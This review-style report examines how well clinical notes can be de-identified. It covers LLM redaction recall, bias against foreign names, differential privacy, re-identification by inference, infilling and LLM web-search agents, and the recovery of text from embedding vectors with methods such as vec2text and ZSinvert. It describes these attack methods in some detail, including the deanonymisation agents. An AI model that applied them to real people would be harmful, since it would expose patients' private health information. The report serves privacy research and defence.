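| HIPAA list | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| HIPAA list and local identifiers | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| The same, with things to leave alone | 96.9% | 82.9% |

The second prompt cut the 61 local misses to 13. The researchers wrote the new prompts after studying errors on these same notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain, at least until it has listed its own abbreviations. More complex set-ups, in which one LLM checked another's work or several LLMs voted, did not achieve a higher F1 than the third prompt.

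The human annotators had also missed identifiers. The LLMs removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these were first counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers, including codes for operating rooms. The team then re-marked the ten notes with the most disagreement and added 227 identifiers. On those ten notes, the first prompt's recall fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although the tool was no worse than before. The fall would probably be smaller across all 100 notes, but a published recall figure can be too high because it leaves out identifiers that both the tool and the annotators missed.

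### What 96.9% recall leaves behind

A recall of 96.9% sounds close to complete. On these notes it leaves

5,322 × (1 − 0.969) ≈ 165

identifiers in the text, or about 1.7 for each of the 97 notes that contained any. At that rate, 100,000 similar notes would still hold about 170,000 identifiers.

Most of the missed identifiers would not be names, since dates made up 72.1% of the marked identifiers and names 22.3%, or roughly 1,190 mentions. Sonnet's recall for names was 92.8% with the first prompt and 97.1% with the second, so it missed about 85 and 34 mentions respectively. Some of these were the names of doctors and nurses. A leftover date reveals less than a name, but it can help identify a patient to someone who already knows when that patient was in hospital, as anyone following the news knew about Governor Weld.

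The average also doesn't show how the missed identifiers are spread across the notes. With the first prompt, every model left at least one marked identifier in at least 35% of the notes. A hospital can't tell which notes these are without reading them. Even if a model removed every marked identifier, the notes would not be legally anonymous if a patient could still be recognised from the remaining text.

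### British, Greek and Dutch records

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tools on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford's public hospitals. Microsoft's commercial de-identification service performed best, with 95.0% recall and 92.8% precision. An early-2024 version of GPT-4, given ten examples, had 92.4% recall. When two clinicians marked identifiers in the same records, scoring one against the other gave a recall of 98.6%. They disagreed only where one of them had overlooked a word.

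The small LLMs were much less useful. Llama-3-8B found 99.0% of the identifiers, but more than 90% of its removals were mistakes. Gemma-7b made up medical history, including an injury one month earlier.

Almost all of the 6,901 names in the Oxford records belonged to staff, and only 31 belonged to patients or relatives. A tool could miss all 31 and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of overall recall, so a hospital should ask for recall on patients' names separately.

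Rorris and colleagues tested the program Morpheus on 500 synthetic Greek discharge summaries, which an LLM wrote to match real layouts. Morpheus removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers. Some identifying text remained in 42% of the notes, usually part of the hospital's name or address from the letterhead. Details linked to the patient, which the researchers counted separately, remained in 52 notes. Most were fragments such as a month and year, but three notes kept a relative's phone number or a companion's surname. No patient's full name, date of birth or hospital number remained. This is a good result for a program that runs on an ordinary laptop, but real notes may contain misspellings and oddities that an LLM would not produce.

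The Dutch results look far worse. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested five LLMs on 102 intensive-care notes. GPT-4o missed the fewest identifiers, removing 569 and missing 310 (65% recall), but it also made 4,848 unnecessary removals. The prompt contained no examples, the list of things to remove included rare diseases and departments, and any surviving fragment of an identifier counted as a leak, so these results do not show that Dutch is harder than English or Greek.

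A rare disease, or an unusual job or accident, may identify a patient, yet no standard list of identifiers covers such details and the other tests mostly leave them out. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues (2025), researchers in Edinburgh, asked an LLM to flag these details in patient records. They report that it could find some of them, but that many of its flags were wrong or posed no real risk. For now, a person would have to review the flags.

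### Names from other languages

Overall recall can also hide differences between patients. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools, all from before LLMs became common for this task, by inserting names from 16 groups into 100 templates based on real discharge records. The tools' performance differed significantly by race and by how common the name was. On average, they found rare names associated with White Americans more often than more common names associated with Asian Americans. They were also poor at detecting names that are English words, including "An", the hardest first name to detect.

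LLMs can still miss names in free text. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLMs on over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. Each name appeared in a two-sentence text that could be about either a person or a thing. Recall, the share of names the models found, was 20–40% lower than for popular American first names. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and a medical note usually gives more clues, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an everyday error rate.

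In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) tested de-identification on text closer to migrants' records. They trained several models on English-language hospital notes with American identifiers, then tested them after replacing the names, addresses and phone numbers with ones typical of speakers of other languages. The recall of BERT, a small language model often used to recognise identifiers, fell from 99% to between 75% and 83%.

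| Identifiers in the notes | BERT's recall | Llama-70B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| American | 99% | 97% |
| French | 83% | 97% |
| Hindi | 80% | 97% |
| Mandarin | 80% | 96% |
| Spanish | 77% | 95% |
| Bengali | 75% | 96% |

The performance of Llama-70B, an LLM that the researchers prompted but did not train, hardly changed, but it was about 200 times slower than BERT and removed more ordinary text. Training BERT on identifiers from many languages solved most of the problem with less computation. Its recall rose above 99% for all five languages and stayed at 98% or more for a language that the researchers had left out of the training.

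These results are encouraging for a clinic that treats refugees, but they do not cover many of its patients. Zambare and colleagues left out Arabic because their software could not generate every kind of Arabic identifier, and they give no figures for Tigrinya, Dari or Pashto names. Xiao and colleagues used broad American racial categories, and Pham and colleagues grouped names by what they resemble. None of the three measured the effect of dialect or used asylum interviews or casework notes. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups of patients, because they were removing details that would define the groups. A clinic or asylum authority would need to insert names like those of its own clients into the kinds of documents it uses and count how many go undetected.

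### Clinical facts lost along the way

Removing too much text can make a note misleading as well as incomplete. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, took 500 needless removals by each of several tools from a collection of Canadian referral letters and one of American discharge summaries. A computer scientist and a physician checked whether each removal had changed clinical information, and physicians then rated how serious the change was.

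| Collection | Tool | Removals that changed clinical information (of 500) | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 |
| Referral letters | Llama-3.3 | 89 | 67 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama-3.3 | 252 | 195 |

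On the referral letters, Llama-3.3 needlessly removed 2,404 words or word fragments, against 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. A larger share of Llama's needless removals changed clinical information, but multiplying each tool's total by its share gives about two harmful removals per letter for Llama and four for the other tool. On the discharge summaries, the same calculation gives nearly 13 per note for Llama. A doctor reading such a summary, or an LLM answering questions from it, could easily miss a past illness or a test result.

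Surrogates make these losses harder to notice than placeholders do, because they don't show that anything was removed. Morpheus altered 2.8% of the clinical details that Rorris and colleagues checked. Three quarters of the altered details were drug names or medical terms named after people, which the tool misclassified as identifiers and replaced with fictional people, places or streets. It never replaced one drug with another.

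### Differential privacy

None of these tools can guarantee how much they will miss. Differential privacy does offer a mathematical guarantee, by adding randomness. Let *M* be a randomised process, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The process is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

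The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person's record was included. With ε = 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 times. The protection is weak at ε = 8, where the limit is nearly 3,000 times.

Miranda and colleagues applied two versions of this idea to the Dutch notes word by word. Metric differential privacy turns each word into a vector, adds random noise and outputs the word closest to the new position. The formula for its privacy guarantee multiplies ε by the distance between words, so a word is harder to tell apart from similar words than from very different ones. RANTEXT picks a replacement from a randomly sized list of similar words.

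To see whether the notes were still useful, the researchers trained a classifier on them to recognise drugs and disorders, then tested it on the original text. They tried values of ε from 8 to 1,024. The table gives the best result for each approach.

| Notes used for training | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 |
| Identifiers removed by an LLM | 0.97 |
| Identifiers removed by a trained recogniser | 0.70 |
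| Differential privacy only | 0.48 |
| Trained recogniser, then differential privacy | 0.51 |
| LLM, then differential privacy | 0.45 |

Even these poor scores needed an ε of 512 or more, and Miranda and colleagues accept that the theoretical guarantee weakens above 10. At ε = 8, the only value they tried below 10, no approach scored more than 0.19. A third of the differential privacy settings produced the same score, 0.1854, probably because the classifier had learned nothing and gave the same answer every time.

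The noise added some protection when an LLM had removed identifiers first, and only that combination kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%. But replacing words at random destroys much of the information about drugs and diagnoses before the privacy guarantee becomes meaningful, and a hospital needs that information to be accurate if an LLM is to summarise its notes.

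## Identifying people from the text that remains

Even if software removes every name, date and number from a patient's note, the remaining text may still identify the patient. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, give the example of the sentence "Volodymyr Zelenskyy is the president of Ukraine". If only the name is removed, the country still identifies him. If the country is removed too, the sentence could be about any of 193 presidents, but if another sentence mentions that he used to be an actor, only a few would fit. Most medical notes contain many such quasi-identifiers.

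### How the text reveals what was removed

The remaining text can also help someone guess the details that the software removed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, explain this with a diagram of causes. They divide the contents of a note into identifying details *S*, such as date of birth and postcode, medical information *M*, and everything else *N*, such as hobbies. All three depend on who the patient is, *I*. Removing identifiers cuts the direct path from *S* to the note, but leaves two indirect ones (an arrow from one item to another means that the first influences the second):

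note ← *M* ← *I* → *S*

note ← *N* ← *I* → *S*

In one example, a note without a birth date or postcode mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is a woman of childbearing age who probably lives in a wealthy area. Standard tools for removing identifiers leave both details in place because the pregnancy is medical information and the riding is a hobby.

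A hospital could remove the medical path by deleting diagnoses, but the notes would then be useless for treatment and most research. Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that perfect de-identification of detailed clinical text is impossible. The diagram alone doesn't show how serious the problem is, because it omits the strength of the correlations. For example, knowing that a patient is probably a woman from Brooklyn still leaves over a million candidates.

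### From guessed details to a person

Jiang and colleagues measured the risk by carrying out a two-step attack. They first trained a model to predict the hidden details from the remaining text, then searched a list for people who matched the predictions. The second step is the same as Sweeney's linkage, except that it uses predicted details instead of recorded ones.

The researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, and removed identifiers with a rule-based tool called Philter. They trained BERT, a small language model, on notes from 80% of the patients to predict six details: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether their area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. They tested it on about 17,000 other patients. BERT predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better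 than guessing on all six details, even with only 1,000 training examples.

For the borough, they also compared three versions of the text.

| Text given to the model | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Identified note | 82.78 |

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks cases. For the Bronx, it is the percentage of pairs, each with one patient from the Bronx and one from elsewhere, in which the model gives the Bronx patient the higher score for living there. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The figures in the table are weighted averages over the boroughs. By this measure, a diagnosis alone is a weak clue to where a patient lives, but it still helps because illness varies between neighbourhoods.

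The de-identified notes scored only 4.43 points below the identified ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. This doesn't follow, because the table only covers guessing boroughs, and a full name identifies a patient whether or not it helps with that. Philter may also have missed some place names or abbreviations for hospital sites, which would make the de-identified notes more revealing than perfectly cleaned ones. This objection applies less to the diagnosis-only result.

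In the second step, the attacker selects everyone on the list who matches the predictions and picks one of them at random. If *P*(group) is the chance that the patient is in the selected group and *n* is the size of the group, then

*P*(re-identified) = *P*(group) × 1/*n*.

Suppose the patient is in the group for 10% of the notes, and the group contains 30 people. The chance of picking the right person is then 0.1 × 1/30, or about 0.33%. An attacker who is unsure of the borough can accept the two most likely ones, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also larger. The researchers tried every such combination. The best one identified the patient about once in 300 attempts (0.34%). Guessing the most common value for every detail succeeded at most about once in 11,000 attempts (0.0091%).

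### What the 0.34% depends on

The attack requires a complete list of the patients, including when they attended and how they were insured. A hospital employee or an insurer might have such a list, but a voter list contains neither detail. The attacker also needs thousands of notes from known patients to train the model. An independent research institute without the list or the notes could not carry out the attack as described, so 0.34% is probably too high for most outsiders.

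The estimate is probably too low for someone who does have the list. BERT dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards. The six details are also coarse, and the attack ignores the unusual job or rare disease that a human reader would notice first. A determined attacker would also look up the people in a group of 30, for instance on social media, rather than pick one at random.

The percentage also falls as the list gets longer, because more people match each description. If a list is ten times as long and each group ten times as large, the chance of picking the right person falls to 0.034%. The expected number of correct picks for this attack then stays at about 58 (17,000 × 0.0034), however many patients are on the list. Jiang and colleagues instead apply the original percentage to the 278 million Americans who live in cities, and estimate that over 800,000 people would be exposed.

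An earlier attack had a much higher success rate. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used notes on heart failure patients from Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. One small neural network turned each note into a vector, and another did the same for each patient's profile, which could include their date of birth, address, sex and record number. The system chose the profile that best matched the note. The researchers tested it on notes processed by three tools for removing identifying details. Even after the most effective tool had masked over 20% of the text, the system matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand people.

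The difference may come mainly from the choice of notes. When Morris and colleagues used the first note on file for each patient, their system was right only 5% of the time. They then selected the notes with the most profile details and let the model read more of each, which raised its accuracy in training to 90% before any masking. The 9% therefore applies to unusually revealing notes. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. The system found one patient from age, sex and city alone, because nobody else in the database shared all three.

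The system also gave some wrong profiles a probability of 95% or more, even when the note still contained the patient's address or record number. Someone who trusted such a match would attribute one person's illness to another.

### Average risk and the risk to one patient

According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's summary, the likelihood of re-identification must be insignificant, but need not be zero, for data to be anonymous. The 0.34% figure is an average, so it can't show whether the data meet this standard.

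Two datasets can have the same average risk of re-identification even if an attacker can identify patients with certainty in only one of them. In one invented dataset of 10,000 patients, every patient matches the same description as 293 others, so an attacker who picks at random has a 1 in 294 chance of being right. The attacker would make about 34 correct picks across the dataset but couldn't tell which ones they were. In a second invented dataset of the same size, 34 patients are the only people who match their descriptions, and the attacker can't match the other 9,966 to anyone. The average risk is 0.34% in both datasets.

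Under the EDPB's guidelines, the first dataset might therefore count as anonymous, but the second would not. Jiang and colleagues report only an average, so their result doesn't show which of the two datasets the New York notes resemble. They point out that even a low probability of exposure is serious for patients with rare medical histories or marginalised identities.

A hospital therefore needs to estimate the risk for each patient. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It criticises recall as a measure of privacy because recall counts every identifier equally, even though a date of birth reveals far more than a person's sex, and living in Rhode Island reveals more than living in California. Combinations of identifiers also matter, since a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

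The researchers took realistic combinations of characteristics from American census data, had an LLM write texts about people with those characteristics, and used 12 tools to remove personal details from the texts. Another LLM then tried to infer the removed details. If it worked out a direct identifier, such as an address, the researchers counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise they estimated how many Americans shared the inferred characteristics, and counted the person as re-identified if the estimate was below five.

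The share of people re-identified was 44% when the original texts stated identifiers in a standard form, and 69% when they used unusual wording. These figures are much higher than the rate for typical patients would be, because the researchers chose people whose characteristics made them easy to single out. An average across all patients would hide the higher risk to these people. Most tools also failed to reduce the risk when the text only implied a characteristic, as pregnancy implies a patient's sex.

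Any estimate of re-identification risk can become outdated as technology improves, so a low success rate with a 2018 model is poor evidence that the same notes are anonymous today.

### Finding a record from a few known facts

People who want to read a patient's record often know the patient already. A colleague or relative needs only a way to find the record that matches what they know. A neighbour of the woman in the invented record might know her nationality, her approximate age and that she has diabetes. If the neighbour found her note, they would also learn about her scars and her detention in Libya.

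In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of search on patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams. They cleaned the descriptions in several ways and gave the attacker three random facts from each original, reworded. An embedding-based search tool found the best-matching record for each fact and selected the record with the most matches. An LLM then judged how much of the original information the attacker could learn from that record.

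| Cleaning method | Right record found | Original information still available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Microsoft's commercial removal tool | 79% | 74% |
| LLM removes details, then rewords the text | 70% | 67% |
| LLM guesses and removes details in three rounds | 54% | 47% |
| Trained model replaces personal details with vaguer wording | 55% | 45% |

The three facts alone revealed about 20% of the original information, so most of what the attacker learned came from the record. Rewording also helped less than one might expect, because a search by meaning can find a fact even when it is worded differently.

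The 74% is not a good estimate for hospital notes. Exam questions describe invented patients and contain few names or addresses, so the commercial tool had little to remove. They probably also contain more distinctive clinical clues than a routine note. Few acquaintances would know some of the random facts, such as what a doctor heard through a stethoscope. A neighbour is more likely to know the first three facts in each description, typically age, sex and main complaint, and when the attacker had only these, the success rate with Microsoft's tool fell from 79% to 62%.

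Xin and colleagues also trained a model with differential privacy to write synthetic patient descriptions. This reduced the available information to about 10%, even at ε = 1,024, where the formal guarantee is very weak. But the descriptions were useless, since an LLM answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with them and 44% with no description.

### Filling in the blanks from other documents

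Someone trying to identify a patient may also have other documents about them, such as a referral letter or an earlier note. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested whether such documents could reveal what a removal tool had masked. Their system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to guess the masked words from a collection of background documents.

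When the collection contained the original Wikipedia biography, the system could find the masked passages and copy them, and it recovered 80% of them exactly. Without the original, it recovered fewer than 10%.

The researchers also tested 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. After the blanks were filled in, a second model ranked the 85 names by how well they fitted each note.

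| Background documents | Blanks filled exactly | Right patient among the top ten names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 62% |
| Structured patient records | 19% | 62% |
| The records and the other original notes | 42% | 78% |
| All of these and the original of the same note | 91% | 99% |

The third row is the most relevant to a leak, because an attacker might well have other notes from the same clinic, while one who already has the original note doesn't need to fill in any blanks. In this test, those other notes more than doubled the share of blanks the system could fill.

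The results for naming patients are less convincing. A random choice of ten names out of 85 would include the right one 12% of the time, but the ranking model's top ten included it 57% of the time even before any blanks were filled in. Charpentier and Lison suspect that the synthetic notes contained accidental clues. They consider the risk of naming the right person fairly small unless the attacker has the original document or a short list of candidates. A hospital's patients with a particular rare disease could easily form such a list.

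A simpler way to link a cleaned note to its original is to search the original collection for an unusual phrase. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) used an LLM to reword phrases that could link a document to its original, which removed about 99.8% of the links in a test on court cases. This method does not protect against searches by meaning. They argue that preventing such searches would distort the text too much, and even small changes of wording can matter in a medical note.

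### Searching the open web

A stranger with no patient list or other documents would have to use public information to identify someone. Until recently this took a skilled investigator hours per person, so most people were safe because nobody would make the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents have changed this.

Researchers collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people use their real names. After removing direct identifiers, they gave an agent a description of each user and let it search the web. The agent named 226 users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and usually gave no answer for the rest. About 90% of the names it gave were right. The process cost $1 to $4 per profile.

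The same researchers also tested the agent on interviews in which scientists described their work with AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts after redacting parts of them. From 33 transcripts, the agent named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could tell from their own checks. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. This test is closer to identifying someone from a medical or asylum record, because Anthropic had redacted the interviews to protect the speakers. But scientists publish papers about their research, which the agent could find. Most patients publish nothing about their illnesses, although some do, and journalists had reported Governor Weld's collapse in detail.

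To identify larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues built a system that matches LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. It uses embeddings to find similar accounts, then LLMs to choose a match or give no answer when confidence is low. With 1,000 candidate accounts, it matched 68.3% of the people correctly (recall), and 90% of its matches were right (precision). With 89,000 candidates, recall was still 55.2%, compared with 0.1% for an older method without LLM reasoning.

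At the 0.34% success rate in New York, an attacker who picks at random gets about one name in 300 right and can't tell which one. By contrast, a system that answers only when its confidence is high produces a list on which nine names out of ten are right. By the EDPB's standard, such an attack can be effective even if it never finds most of the people in the data.

However, every person in the matching test had an account among the candidates. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the person is on the list at all, and this lowers precision. Let *π* be the share of people who are on the list. Of those people, the system matches a share *r* correctly and a share *w* to the wrong person. It also wrongly matches a share *f* of the people who are not on the list. Then

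precision = *πr* / (*πr* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose *r* is 50%, *w* is zero and *f* is 1%. All the matches are right if everyone is on the list, but precision falls to about 34% if only one person in 100 is on it. The attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit accounts that the researchers had split in two, one version of the system found 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision, even when only one user in 10,000 had a match.

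People who write more are also easier to find. In a test on film discussions, the system matched 3.1% of users who mentioned one film in both forums, and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. A long casework file may likewise be easier to match to a person than a short clinic note, but only if the same details appear elsewhere.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high, because people who link their accounts publicly probably take less care to stay anonymous. They also did not test medical records, so the 68% is weak evidence of how many patients an agent could find. The cost matters more for the legal test, because almost anyone can afford a search that costs a few dollars. A hospital that wants to rule out this kind of attack would have to show that little in its notes can be matched to anything online.

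## Recovering text from embeddings

A hospital that embeds its notes creates a second copy of them as numbers. Researchers have found ways to turn these numbers back into text, although many engineers had assumed that nobody could read them.

### From a note to a vector

Software first cuts a note into passages, which may be a sentence or several paragraphs long. The embedding model, or encoder, splits each passage into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a list of numbers for each token, based on the token and the words around it. It then typically averages these lists into a single vector. Each encoder's vectors have a fixed length, however long the passage is. The openly available encoder GTR-base produces 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536.

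To find passages that match a question, the software calculates the cosine, *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|), between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *d*. Here *q·d* means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |*q*| is the square root of the sum of *q*'s squared numbers. If the vectors had only two numbers each, say (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in one of them would not change it.

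No single number in a vector stands for a word, and vectors "look like random numbers" to a human reader (The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*), so they seemed safe to share. A company can send only the vectors to a hosted vector database and keep the text on its own computers. The database returns the position of the best match, and the company looks up the passage itself. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025), people have traditionally regarded this as more private than sending the text.

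Many vector stores also hold the original passages, so an attacker who breaks into one of these can read the text directly. Recovering text from vectors, known as inversion, matters when the vectors are kept or shared without the text, such as in a rented database or a research dataset.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

An encoder works in only one direction, but an attacker who can run it can test guesses. Let *φ*(*x*) be the vector of a text *x*, and let *e* be the stolen vector. The attacker looks for

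*x̂* = arg max over *x* of cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*),

which means the text whose vector is closest to the stolen one. If the cosine is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly right. Trying every possible text is out of the question, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^143 sequences of 32 tokens.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained language models to make good guesses at the text instead. In their method, vec2text, one model writes a first guess from the stolen vector, and the program embeds that guess. A second model then uses the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the text of the guess to write a corrected version. The cycle repeats up to 50 times. The table shows how vec2text recovered a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, with his name correct from the first round.

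| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | Painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess differed from the original only by a comma. The method depends on embedding each guess. In one comparison, vec2text recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2%.

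With its best settings, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, which are a sentence or two long. The attack was also affordable. The slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors (GPUs), and embedding five million passages of training text cost about $35 at 2023 prices.

Morris and colleagues also tried vec2text on MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive-care records. The published records contain no names, so the researchers used a version with fake names inserted, selected notes with at least one name and cut each note to 32 tokens. vec2text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the texts exactly. It was less accurate on specialised medical terms and sometimes garbled names, turning "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson". If a hospital embeds its notes before removing the names, the names may therefore still be recoverable from the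 vectors.

### Inversion without a new model for each encoder

vec2text needs a separate inversion model for each encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed this requirement with a method called ZSinvert. It asks an ordinary LLM to tell a story and, after each token, keeps the 30 continuations whose vectors are closest to the stolen one. It then asks for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model can combine several attempts into a better one. The researchers trained this model once, on text recovered from one encoder's vectors, and it also improved the results for three other encoders.

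The attacker has to be able to run the encoder that made the vectors, but some newer attacks need only a substitute encoder or a few leaked pairs of texts and vectors, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Hiding which encoder a hospital uses may therefore not help much.

Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on the first 32 tokens of emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. They showed GPT-4 each original and its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. They report that between 82% and 92% of the emails leaked information by this measure, depending on the encoder. A reconstruction counted as a leak even if it recovered only the gist. For example, an email congratulating someone on a promotion came back as garbled congratulations that still mentioned the promotion. Reconstructions from the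 encoder with the highest leakage rate, 92%, had the lowest word overlap with the originals, at 22%.

The test shows that an attacker can usually recover what a short email is about. It doesn't show how many of the emails contained sensitive information, or how often ZSinvert recovered it. But the subject of some records is itself sensitive. If a vector came from the files of a clinic for torture survivors, even a rough reconstruction could reveal what had happened to someone.

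Inverting each email took about 30 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, 100,000 vectors would take 35 days, or less with more GPUs.

### Commercial encoders and health questions

The encoders Vec2text originally attacked are now old. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained it to attack two newer commercial encoders, text-embedding-3-small and mistral-embed from the French company Mistral, as well as GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and any spaces at the start or end.

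| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Reworded general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Computer code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts behind the 47.4% figure were instructions to a chatbot that contained words such as "patient" or "symptom", not medical records. Many probably began with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess with little help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how well their models would do without the vector, and they caution against applying the results to clinical notes. They also trained each model only once and used only English text.

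On the other hand, they allowed only five rounds of correction and followed a single guess at each step. The original vec2text got its best results with 50 rounds and several guesses at a time, so an attacker using those settings might recover more.

### Longer clinical passages

Exact recovery gets much harder as passages get longer. Against an older OpenAI encoder, vec2text exactly recovered 60.9% of 32-token passages, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on the longer passages and got 8.1%. They also found that the attack works best on texts of the length it was trained on, and that it did worse than first reported on some unfamiliar material. On biomedical texts averaging 127 tokens, it scored 8.6 out of 100 for matching the original word sequences, compared with 22.8 in the original study.

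However, an attacker may not need the exact wording. ZSinvert's word overlap stayed around 50% for passages of 16 to 128 tokens, though this figure includes common words such as "the".

The test closest to a long clinical note used summaries of clinical trials, averaging 304 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to take a vector as part of its prompt and write out the text behind it. The embeddings of the reconstructed summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.70 for the published version of vec2text, which was never trained on texts this long. Since even a method that performs poorly on such texts scores 0.70, a score of 0.87 suggests that the reconstruction describes a similar trial, but not that the numbers or names are right. Trial summaries may also be easier to reconstruct than one patient's story, because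 they follow a standard structure and describe groups of patients.

None of these tests used full-length patient notes. Embedding longer passages probably makes it harder to recover a name or date, but it is unlikely to hide the main diagnosis.

### Defences and their cost

The hospital can search the vectors because they carry the meaning of the text. Anyone else who has the vectors and can run the encoder can search them too. They could embed the phrase "beatings in detention in Libya" and look for the closest vectors without reconstructing any notes. A defence has to remove enough detail from the vectors to prevent inversion while keeping enough meaning for useful searches.

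The simplest defence is to add random noise to each vector. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount reduced search quality by only 2% and cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its previous level. But they had trained vec2text on vectors without noise. The same amount of noise barely affected ZSinvert, which still recovered about half the words. Ten times as much noise reduced its accuracy but also made the vectors useless for searching.

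Rounding the numbers in each vector affects search quality even less. When Seputis and colleagues stored each number with only 8 bits of precision, search quality hardly changed on any of five datasets. Vec2text's reconstruction score fell from 63 to 21 on a medical dataset, but only from 36 to 27 on a set of short questions. Again, the attacking model had not been trained on rounded vectors, and one that had been might recover more text.

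Another proposal is to multiply all the vectors by a secret number. This does not work because the information lies in a vector's direction, as the cosine formula shows. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can rescale every vector to length 1.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARSE, a method that adds noise to embeddings. The data owner first chooses what to protect, such as ages or diseases. SPARSE compares the vectors of sentences with and without the relevant words to learn which positions in the vector change most, then adds more noise to those positions than to the others. The noise satisfies metric differential privacy, which Miranda and colleagues also used on the Dutch notes.

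The researchers tested SPARSE on MIMIC-III sentences averaging 15 words and retrained vec2text on the noisy vectors to make the test harder. The table shows how often the attack recovered the sensitive words.

| Protected detail | No noise | Equal noise everywhere | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
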